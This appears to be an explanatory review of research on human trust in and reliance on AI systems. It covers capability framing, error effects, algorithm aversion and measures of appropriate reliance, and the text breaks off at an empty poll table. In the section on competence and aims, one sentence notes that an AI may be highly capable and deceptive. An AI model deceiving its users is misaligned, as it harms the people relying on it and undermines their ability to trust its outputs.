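# Do people trust less capable AI more, and does that make its use safer?

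## What trust, reliance and "less capable" mean

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) examines how people decide whether to depend on machines that advise them or act for them. It grew out of studies of autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and now covers chatbots and other systems built on language models, the programs that generate text. Much of it is motivated by two mistakes people sometimes make, accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Either mistake can lead to financial loss or death. How capable the machine seems may affect both mistakes. Someone who thinks an assistant is weak may check its work closely or ignore it altogether. So whether less capable AI is safer to use depends on both how often it errs and how people use it.

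### Trust and reliance

One of the most cited definitions of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on machines that select data, make decisions or control processes. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output or letting it act.

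Trust and reliance don't always go together, as *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser, perhaps suspecting that a bonus motivates the recommendation, and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation that looks wrong.

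Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or feel confident enough to do without it.

Studies have found only a loose link between trust and reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that trust and dependence had a low average correlation across people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation (r = .425) between what participants said about relying on an AI system and how far they followed its recommendations, though the questionnaire answers accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation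 in behaviour.

People may say they trust AI more or less than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, possibly because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes look high. It also cites a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A survey showing that people distrust some kind of AI is therefore weak evidence that they will check its work.

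### Calibration, misuse and disuse

More trust is not always better, because some systems are not trustworthy. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do, "overtrust" when it exceeds that, and "distrust" when it falls short.

They add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A person could trust an assistant roughly the right amount overall, but too much on law and too little on spelling.

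The standard terms for what people then do come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on human use of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much. (In writing on AI safety, "misuse" often means malicious use instead.) Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

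Complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, is one cause of misuse. Disuse often has a more reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which result when designers overlook how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, an alarm that sounds wrongly on 1 per cent of the other 999 will produce about ten false alarms for every real fault.

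*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, measured misuse and disuse as error rates. Participants saw about 200 pictures of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was there. Before they answered, they saw the result from an automated detector that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. Participants' error rate was .27 when the detector was wrong (misuse) and .13 when it was right (disuse). The misuse rate was higher at every level of reliability.

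In related experiments, participants answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end, they chose whether to earn rewards for their own answers or for the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better, 81 per cent still chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, since people who see the verdict first can rely on it instead of searching for themselves. That seems plausible, but the tasks also differed. In one case people judged each picture, and in the other they made a single choice about rewards.

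### Measuring appropriate reliance

These error rates leave something out. A participant who erred along with the detector may have followed it into the mistake, or may have been about to miss the soldier anyway. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two possibilities by having people decide, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. From the two answers they calculate two fractions:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
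- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose someone sorts 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Unaided, this reader gets 60 right. The AI gets 75 right.

| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps all 45 right answers |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 18, stays wrong in 12 |
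| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 9, gives way in 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong in all 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 9/15, also 60 per cent. The final score is 45 + 18 + 9 = 72. The advice raised the reader's score, but accepting all of it would have raised the score more.

Another reader gives the same first answers but switches to the AI's answer in 21 of the 30 cases where only the AI is right, and in 3 of the 15 where only the reader is right. This reader switches correctly 70 per cent of the time and keeps a correct answer 80 per cent of the time. The final score is 45 + 21 + 12 = 78, better than the person or the AI alone. Both readers changed their minds 24 times, so counting how often each followed the AI would not distinguish them.

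Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases like the second reader's, where the final decisions are better than both the person's own and the AI's. By a less demanding standard, from earlier work on automation that they cite, a person who is right only 50 per cent of the time would be relying appropriately by always following a machine that is 99 per cent reliable. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the person and machine together do no better than the machine alone. The choice between these standards matters more as AI becomes more capable relative to its users.

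The two fractions also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the outset, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used these fractions, and ten used an older scheme that counts accepting any wrong output as overreliance. The other two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The older scheme would count all 16 wrong outputs that the first reader accepted, while the fractions count only the 6 that overturned a right answer. The other ten wrong outputs still matter for safety, because agreement can end a check that might have found the mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points to earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

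In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues gave 200 people 16 hotel reviews each. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its answer in 29.59 per cent of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in 71.87 per cent of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers interpreted the first figure as severe underreliance, meaning that people who were wrong rejected right advice. But the researchers had picked the reviews so that half the AI's advice was wrong, so it is hard to fault participants for being reluctant to follow it.

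A second group also saw which words had led to each verdict. The rate of switching rose to 38.87 per cent, a statistically borderline increase, while the rate of holding firm barely changed, at 69.45 per cent. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

The two fractions sometimes move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice than explanations that only listed features. Compared with no explanation, they also made people less likely to hold firm against wrong advice.

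Such results apply only partly to everyday use. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Someone who opens a chatbot usually has no answer yet. If Dzindolet and colleagues are right about timing, these experiments may make people look more stubborn than they are in ordinary use. The fractions can also be calculated only when there is a known right answer, and much of what a language model writes, such as a plan or a draft letter, has none.

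### Three senses of "less capable"

An AI system can be "less capable" in three senses. It may make more mistakes. It may perform as well as before but carry a description that lowers its perceived capability, which is how able users believe it to be. Describing a system this way is called capability framing. Or a developer may deliberately restrict what the system knows, which tasks it takes on or how much it may do unasked, which makes it a limited assistant.

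"Less capable" could describe three different changes to an assistant that answers questions about medicines. It could be replaced with an older model that gives more wrong doses. It could be labelled "experimental", which doesn't change its errors and can only affect whether users notice them. Or it could be confined to the official leaflets, which may well reduce its errors but would leave it unable to answer some questions. A pocket calculator, for example, is extremely restricted and hardly ever wrong.

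A finding about one of these changes may not hold for the others. Even if a modest label leads people to check more, a worse model may not be safer, because the extra checking would have to catch more errors than the worse model adds. People who check inaccurate systems carefully may still be careless with a narrow assistant that almost never fails. Some experiments also change two things at once. In the soldier-spotting study, participants knew how accurate their detector was, so those with the 60-per-cent version had a worse aid and knew it was worse.

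### Competence and aims

A person may doubt that a system can do the job or that it is working in their interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that the assistant can do the job, from alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Lee and See had already distinguished a machine's performance from its purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do.

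Some philosophers object that software has no motives, and that talk of trusting it confuses a tool with a person. Everett and colleagues reply that people judge AI systems in these terms anyway. Developers also have motives, even if software does not. The distinction between ability and motives therefore still holds, and a system can rate well on one and badly on the other. For example, Everett and colleagues note that an AI may be highly capable and deceptive.

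Questionnaires often don't separate trust in an AI's competence from trust in its intentions. The trust score in the hotel-review experiment combined whether the AI could "provide reliable support" with whether it would keep the user's "best interests in mind". *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an assistant for reading Reddit posts, measures perceived good intentions, honesty and expertise separately. Without that separation, a low score for a powerful system is hard to interpret, because it could reflect doubts about competence or about aims. Better performance can relieve only doubts about competence, and if the aims are bad, greater competence makes the system more dangerous.

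### What would count as safer

The most familiar harm is an error that nobody catches. Schemmer and colleagues describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but follows wrong AI advice and misses it. For harms like this, the number of uncaught errors matters more than the rate at which people resist wrong advice. In the hotel-review example, the first reader accepted 6 of 15 wrong verdicts. Suppose a better AI gave only 5 wrong verdicts and the reader, now less watchful, accepted 4 of them. Relative self-reliance would have fallen from 60 to 20 per cent, but the reader would have lost 4 right answers instead of 6.

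Rejecting useful help can do as much damage as following bad advice. A physician who misses a tumour and then dismisses a correct warning leaves the patient no better off than a physician misled by bad advice. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments focus on overreliance, so this opposite error has received less study.

The measures above do not capture harmful actions by the system itself, because they apply only when a person decides after hearing advice. Automation that acts can remove that decision. Dzindolet and colleagues recount how, in December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines jet descending towards Cali, Colombia, picked the wrong navigation beacon from a list on the flight computer. The computer carried out the crew's mistake and began turning the aircraft towards Bogotá, and the aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards. Limits on what a system may do without confirmation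 can prevent some harms of this kind even if nobody's trust in the system changes.

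## How descriptions of an AI's ability change what users think of it

The easiest way to make an AI seem less capable is to reword its introduction. This capability framing is also easy to study, because researchers can give everyone the same system and vary only how they describe it. Two theories from psychology predict opposite results.

### Assimilation and contrast

In assimilation, people see what they have been led to expect. A user who has heard that a chatbot is brilliant notices its good answers, excuses the bad ones and rates it highly. In contrast effects, people judge by the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a decent chatbot disappoints that same user but impresses someone who expected little.

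A simple formula puts both theories on one scale. Let E be the rating a person expects to give, X the rating the experience would earn without any expectations, and R the rating the person gives afterwards:

R = X + b(E − X)

When two groups have the same experience with an AI, the gap between their final ratings is b times the gap between their expectations. If b is positive, the description moves ratings towards it, which is called assimilation. If b is negative, the description moves ratings away from it, which is called contrast. If b is zero, the description no longer affects ratings once people have used the AI.

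### A travel chatbot introduced as a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the theories by hiring five customer-support workers to pose as a chatbot. Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and chose two flights and a hotel. The workers searched a fixed database, kept their tone neutral and said so when they had no information. They did not know which description a participant had read.

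Each description compared the bot to a kind of person. People in a preliminary survey thought "trained professional travel assistant" sounded competent and warm, and "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold. They thought "toddler" sounded warm but incompetent, and "inexperienced teenager" neither warm nor competent. The first study had 140 participants, including a group that read no description. On scales from 1 to 5, the average ratings were:

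| Measure | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, expected before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, judged after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The usability gap reversed, from 0.69 in favour of the competent-sounding bot before the chat to 0.44 in favour of the incompetent-sounding one afterwards, so b is about −0.64. The conversations don't seem to explain the reversal, since an analysis of the words people used found no significant differences between the groups.

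Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people forgive less when they expect competence, but their figures support only the milder claim that these people are less pleasantly surprised than others. On average, even those who expected a competent bot found it more usable than they had predicted (3.58 against 3.10). The study also did not vary how many mistakes the bot made, so it can't show how a description changes people's reactions to errors.

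In a second study, with about 20 people per description, intention to adopt fell as the described competence rose. It averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional, but only the toddler differed significantly from any of the others. Willingness to cooperate fell from 4.50 for the toddler to 3.52 for a "middle schooler", then rose to 3.87 for the professional. The evidence therefore supports a benefit from one extreme description better than a general rule that describing an AI as less competent helps.

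The third study asked 80 new people which bots they would like to try, without letting them use one. Interest averaged 2.95 for the competent-sounding bots and 1.50 for the incompetent-sounding ones. People also said they would be less willing to cooperate with the incompetent-sounding bots or tolerate their errors. So a modest description may please the people who use a system, but it also puts people off trying it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting users with a competent image and lowering expectations once the conversation starts, for instance by having a bot advertised as a "professional" introduce itself as a trainee.

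These studies don't show that people trust less capable AI more, because every bot had the same human ability behind it and none of the studies measured trust in a particular answer. They measured adoption by whether people would keep using the service, and cooperation by whether they would cooperate with the bot or help it. Someone who enjoys using a "toddler" bot might still check every fare it quotes, or might be so charmed that they check none.

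### Real models, oversold and undersold

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used real language models and got a different result. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first saw a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity against others in its family. The page was accurate for a third of participants, oversold the model to another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it to the rest.

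Participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to recreate a target image, drafted a message applying for a sales job and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before starting, they had rated how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, and how intelligent:

| Description | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
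| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After three tasks, ratings had risen among people with undersold models and fallen among people with oversold ones. The changes were larger when the description and the model were further apart. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, so b was between 0 and 1, and ratings were still biased towards the description.

People produced better work with more capable models, but how the model was described made no significant difference to quality. In a regression on standardised scores from an AI judge, each step up in model tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006), while each step up in description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 (p = 0.276). The AI judge's scores matched human ratings only loosely, and human raters agreed just as loosely with one another, so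 noise in the scores could hide a small effect of the description.

The quality of people's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when people felt that the model had met their expectations and when they had become more confident about working with it. This casts some doubt on the idea that experience will correct a misleading description, because the experiences that changed opinions were only loosely connected with how good the work was.

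The descriptions affected how people worked, most clearly on the task with initials. People with oversold models sent more messages, and shorter ones, with less time between them, while people with undersold models wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration. The phrases the oversold group submitted were also closer to the model's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their similarity to the closest message from the model averaged 0.32, compared with 0.17 in the undersold group.

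In this study, people given the modest description copied less, and copying is closer to reliance than anything Khadpe and colleagues measured. But some of the difference may come from the models, because the groups had different models as well as different descriptions. Nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model and two-thirds of the undersold group had a top-tier one. Copying a funny phrase also isn't overreliance, because a funny phrase has no right answer. On the job message, people in every group stayed close to the model's draft.

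The unchanged quality also may not carry over to other tasks. Morabito and colleagues point out that in experiments on advice, accepting or rejecting the advice decides whether the final answer is right, so a change in trust directly changes accuracy. In their own tasks, the model produced usable material whatever people thought of it. A misleading description could do little damage there, but it might do a great deal where someone has to notice a wrong dose or a false citation.

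### Why one gap reversed and the other only shrank

The two studies conflict less when changes in opinion are separated from final opinions. In both experiments, people who expected less revised their opinions upwards by more. That happens whenever b is below 1, so it doesn't distinguish contrast from ordinary correction. Suppose two people expect to rate a system 2 and 4, and the experience is worth a 3. If b is 0.5, they end at 2.5 and 3.5, so the optimist still rates the system higher. If b is −0.5, they end at 3.5 and 2.5, so the pessimist now rates it higher. The studies disagree only about whether the pessimists ended up with a higher opinion than the optimists.

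Some of the difference in results might come from what each study measured. A person could think a "toddler" bot less intelligent than a "professional" one and still prefer to use it again. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Khadpe and colleagues also found a reversal in usability, which is close to the usefulness and ease of use that Morabito and colleagues measured.

The size of the mismatch between description and performance looks like a more promising explanation. An AI described as a toddler that can compare flight packages is far more surprising than a model that does somewhat better than its page suggested. In the second travel study, only the toddler description had a clear benefit, and the descriptions that undersold language models were much less extreme. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022)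 describes an earlier experiment with video games that fits this account. Players who saw good ratings beforehand rated the game higher if it lived up to them, but judged it more harshly if it was plainly poor.

A description may also influence people more when they can't easily judge how well a system has done. The travel bot either found a suitable package or didn't, but it is much harder to say how good a funny phrase is. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, offers some support for this. It tested priming, in which researchers plant a belief before people use a system, with a chatbot for mental health. The researchers told each of 310 people that the bot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. About half used a bot built on the language model GPT-3, and the rest used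 a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

With GPT-3, agreement that the bot was trustworthy averaged 5.13 out of 7 in the "caring" group, 4.59 in the "no motives" group and 3.81 in the "manipulative" group. With ELIZA, the averages were 1.83, 1.88 and 2.02, with no significant difference. Users agreed strongly that ELIZA often talked nonsense, and they distrusted it whichever description they were given. But its scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that there was little room for a difference to appear.

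These descriptions were about motives, but they also affected judgements of ability. People told that the GPT-3 bot was caring gave it 4.52 for effective mental health advice, against 3.58 from people told that it was manipulative. A description may also change the conversation itself. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, people who believed the bot was caring wrote to it more warmly as the chat went on, and it replied in kind. The researchers grouped people for that analysis by what they believed at the end, so an unpleasant conversation could equally have made people suspicious of the bot. If beliefs do shape the conversation in this way, two people using the same language model no longer have the same experience, and X in the formula differs between them. The travel study largely avoided this problem by having its workers stay neutral.

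Time within the experiment is a weaker explanation, because both experiments lasted a single session and the original impression survived in the one with more tasks. The years between the experiments could matter more. By 2026 many participants had used chatbots and heard of the models named on the page, which may have helped the impression left by a plausible description last. However, Morabito and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on how often people used chatbots.

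One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would give different groups the same model, described as a toddler, as an older model, accurately, or not at all, and set both open-ended tasks and tasks with right answers. If the size of the mismatch matters, only the toddler description should produce a reversal. If clear evidence of performance matters, reversals should appear only on the tasks with right answers. If the choice of measure matters, the same people should rate the "toddler" as less intelligent but be more willing to use it again. Researchers could also use the tasks with right answers to check whether any group caught more errors, and repeat the measurements over several weeks to see how long the effects last.

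### When a cleverer-sounding label lowers trust

A description can be as short as a single term. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) asked 397 people about one of ten terms each for a decision-making system, including how competent they thought such a system was. In a second study, 622 people read about a system or a human manager making a decision at work. The decision-maker rated a call-centre employee's performance in one story and chose which machine part a factory worker should check in the other. Within each story, only the term for the decision-maker varied.

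| Term | Competence (1–5) | Trust to judge staff (1–7) | Trust to assign maintenance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | not asked | 4.61 | 5.38 |

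People's trust in a system to assign maintenance broadly rose with the competence its name suggested, but their trust in it to assess employees broadly fell. For example, "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "sophisticated statistical model", yet people trusted it less to assess an employee. Six terms are too few to establish a pattern, and different people rated competence and trust. The terms also differ in other ways, such as how familiar and humanlike they sound. Still, the results suggest that sounding more capable doesn't always earn more trust. When a system assesses call-centre staff, people may care more about whether it is fair than how capable it is.

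The task affected trust more than the term did. Changing the term moved trust by at most 1.19 points, while changing the task moved it by 2.46 points for "artificial intelligence". When participants in the first study judged whether a system would do better or worse than a human at 13 specific jobs, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans made people treat every term as "not a human". These studies did not measure behaviour, and participants had no recommendations to accept or reject.

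Few of these experiments measure trust in a system's outputs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) did, and found that participants trusted language models' outputs more after watching a video that presented the models as tools than after one that presented them as companions (4.77 against 4.31).

### Modest descriptions that people ignore

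A modest description can make people more careful only if they believe it, and they often don't. In the mental health experiment, 88 per cent of people told that the bot was caring believed it, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative did.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether warning people that an AI performs badly lowers their expectations of it. Participants had to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told one group that an AI system would adjust the pace of the task, that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was unreliable and risky. They told another group that the system was reliable and improved performance. No AI was actually used. Both groups expected to do better with the supposed AI switched on, and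 an online study with 95 people confirmed that the warning did not lower expectations.

Merely mentioning AI seems to raise people's expectations. In earlier work, Kosch and colleagues told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, although the puzzles were not being adapted. People expected to do better with the supposed AI, and in one of the two experiments they still believed afterwards that they had done better. Their error rates did not differ significantly with and without it.

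But the toddler comparison and the page underselling a language model did lower expectations. Both gave people something specific to compare the system with, such as a small child or a newer model with higher scores. "Unreliable" and "risky" leave people to decide for themselves how bad the system is, and they may well have seen such words on products that worked well. A label such as "experimental" could fail for the same reason.

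Accurate figures for a system's reliability may work better than modest descriptions of it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that detects underwater mines, summarises earlier research on telling operators how reliable an automated system is. Operators who weren't told developed unrealistic expectations, while those who were told tended to monitor the system and rely on it more appropriately.

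## How trust changes with errors and experience

Users soon see for themselves how well a system works, however it was described to them, and eventually they see it fail. How much a failure changes their behaviour depends on what they expected, what they think went wrong and what else they could rely on.

### What a visible error does

An error can change trust only if someone notices it, which is easy when a navigation app leads to a locked gate and hard when a chatbot invents a plausible date. The user then has to decide whether the error was a fluke or a sign of a weakness that will recur. They revise their estimate of how often the system is right and compare the system with the alternative, which may be worse.

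Dzindolet and colleagues, who ran the soldier-spotting experiments, think many people start out believing automation is almost perfect, so its mistakes are easy to notice and remember. In further experiments published in 2003, participants at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

A small calculation shows how the starting belief could have this effect. Suppose someone expects a human adviser to be right 95 per cent of the time, having seen 19 right answers and one wrong one. After one more mistake, the record is 19 out of 21, so they expect the adviser to be right about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose they also expect a machine to be right 95 per cent of the time, because they think there is a 90 per cent chance that it works perfectly and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and right only half the time (0.9 ×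 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95). A single mistake shows that the machine is faulty, so they now expect it to be right 50 per cent of the time.

If people believe that a machine either works or doesn't, it is logical for them to lose trust sharply after an error. Few people hold this belief so starkly, and it suits a light switch much better than a system that is right most of the time.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

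Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond to seeing a statistical model make mistakes. Participants watched forecasts by the model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

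Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first answer towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 70, hears 80 and settles on 74 has moved 40 per cent of the way.

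The two findings are compatible, because people may well start out favouring an algorithm's advice and turn against it after seeing it fail. Logg and colleagues note that *Algorithm Aversion* is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though other writers have cited it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues found that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, instead of having to accept or reject them outright.

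Reading about a system's record may also affect people differently from watching it make mistakes. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from a study that concluded that patients always prefer a human. They found that this was true only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people moved towards it, but many others did not change their preference.

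*Algorithm Aversion* suggests that people can come to trust a capable system less than a worse human adviser because they have seen the system make mistakes. None of this suggests that people prefer machines for being less capable.

### How errors affect the use of generative AI

Generative AI can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. The 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. Each person was randomly assigned to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

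Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so someone who thinks success is 60 per cent likely should bid 30 cents.

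| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of a chance at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors led to lower bids. The estimated drop was 3 cents from one error to three (p = 0.009) and 2 cents from three to five (p = 0.028). These effects are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations if 5 cents is about 0.3 standard deviations, as the researchers' pilot data suggested.

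The bids were below the value of the chance in every group, perhaps because participants doubted their own prompts. The bids also responded weakly to the tools' performance. The success rate of the worst-performing tool was 44 per cent lower than that of the best, but the average bid was only 22 per cent lower. Participants don't seem to have abandoned a tool as soon as it made an error, but they all saw at least one, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the first. They also had no human forecaster to turn to, so the experiment doesn't directly test algorithm aversion.

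Reliance did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, an estimated difference of 1 cent before rounding (p = 0.161). This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails at something easy. On a questionnaire, however, easy-task errors lowered participants' expectations of AI more than hard-task errors did (a difference of 0.09, p = 0.036). Perhaps people thought less of the tool but did not think its chance of success on the next diagram had changed much.

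Which tasks the tool got wrong could still have a small effect on bids. The researchers chose a sample large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents, but adding two more errors changed bids by only 2 or 3 cents. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task ones. More familiar participants may already have known that AI can fail at simple things. How easily people can spot a pattern of errors may matter more than which tasks the tool gets wrong, and both patterns in this study were fairly easy to spot.

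Experience can also teach people when to stop relying on a system. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), nine teams of experienced trivia players competed in tournaments with AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer without asking anyone, and the team lost points if it answered wrongly before the end of the question. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from buzzing in. In one game, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

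An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and they achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how each AI would do. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came too late, when the AI could already have lost the team points. Teams could still see a muted AI's suggestions on questions they discussed together, so they could use its knowledge even if they distrusted its timing. These players also learned quickly whether an answer was right, whereas people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal information may never find out.

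### Following a robot that had just failed

Some people keep relying on a machine even after seeing it perform badly. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in.

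All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. In small follow-up tests, some people followed a robot even after an experimenter had said it was broken, or when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The experiment shows that visible incompetence doesn't always stop people from relying on a robot. It doesn't show that incompetence made people trust the robot more, since everyone in both groups followed it. The alarm left little time to think, and a robot pointing to an exit in a smoky corridor looks as though somebody put it there for that purpose. Participants might also have thought that a robot could be bad at finding meeting rooms but good at evacuations. In earlier simulations by the same research group, people lost trust in a robot that had made mistakes. It may be easier to reject such a robot on a screen than in a building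 that seems to be on fire.

People's suspicion of weak systems may not make those systems safer, because someone who is suspicious of a system in a calm moment may still follow it in an emergency, when a mistake could do the most damage.

### Trust and use as AI improved

Experiments last minutes or hours, but polls can show how attitudes have changed over the years as AI has improved. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 5,119 American adults were surveyed in February, most of them online, and 49 per cent said they ever use an AI chatbot. In 2024, 33 per cent said they had ever used one. The older wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the real growth was probably larger. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November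 2025.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, included a question about accuracy. It asked how confident people were that information from AI chatbots or search results was "reliable and factual". The answers improved between 2024 and 2026, but views of AI's effect on society got worse:

| Opinion among American adults | Earlier | 2026 |
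|---|---|---|
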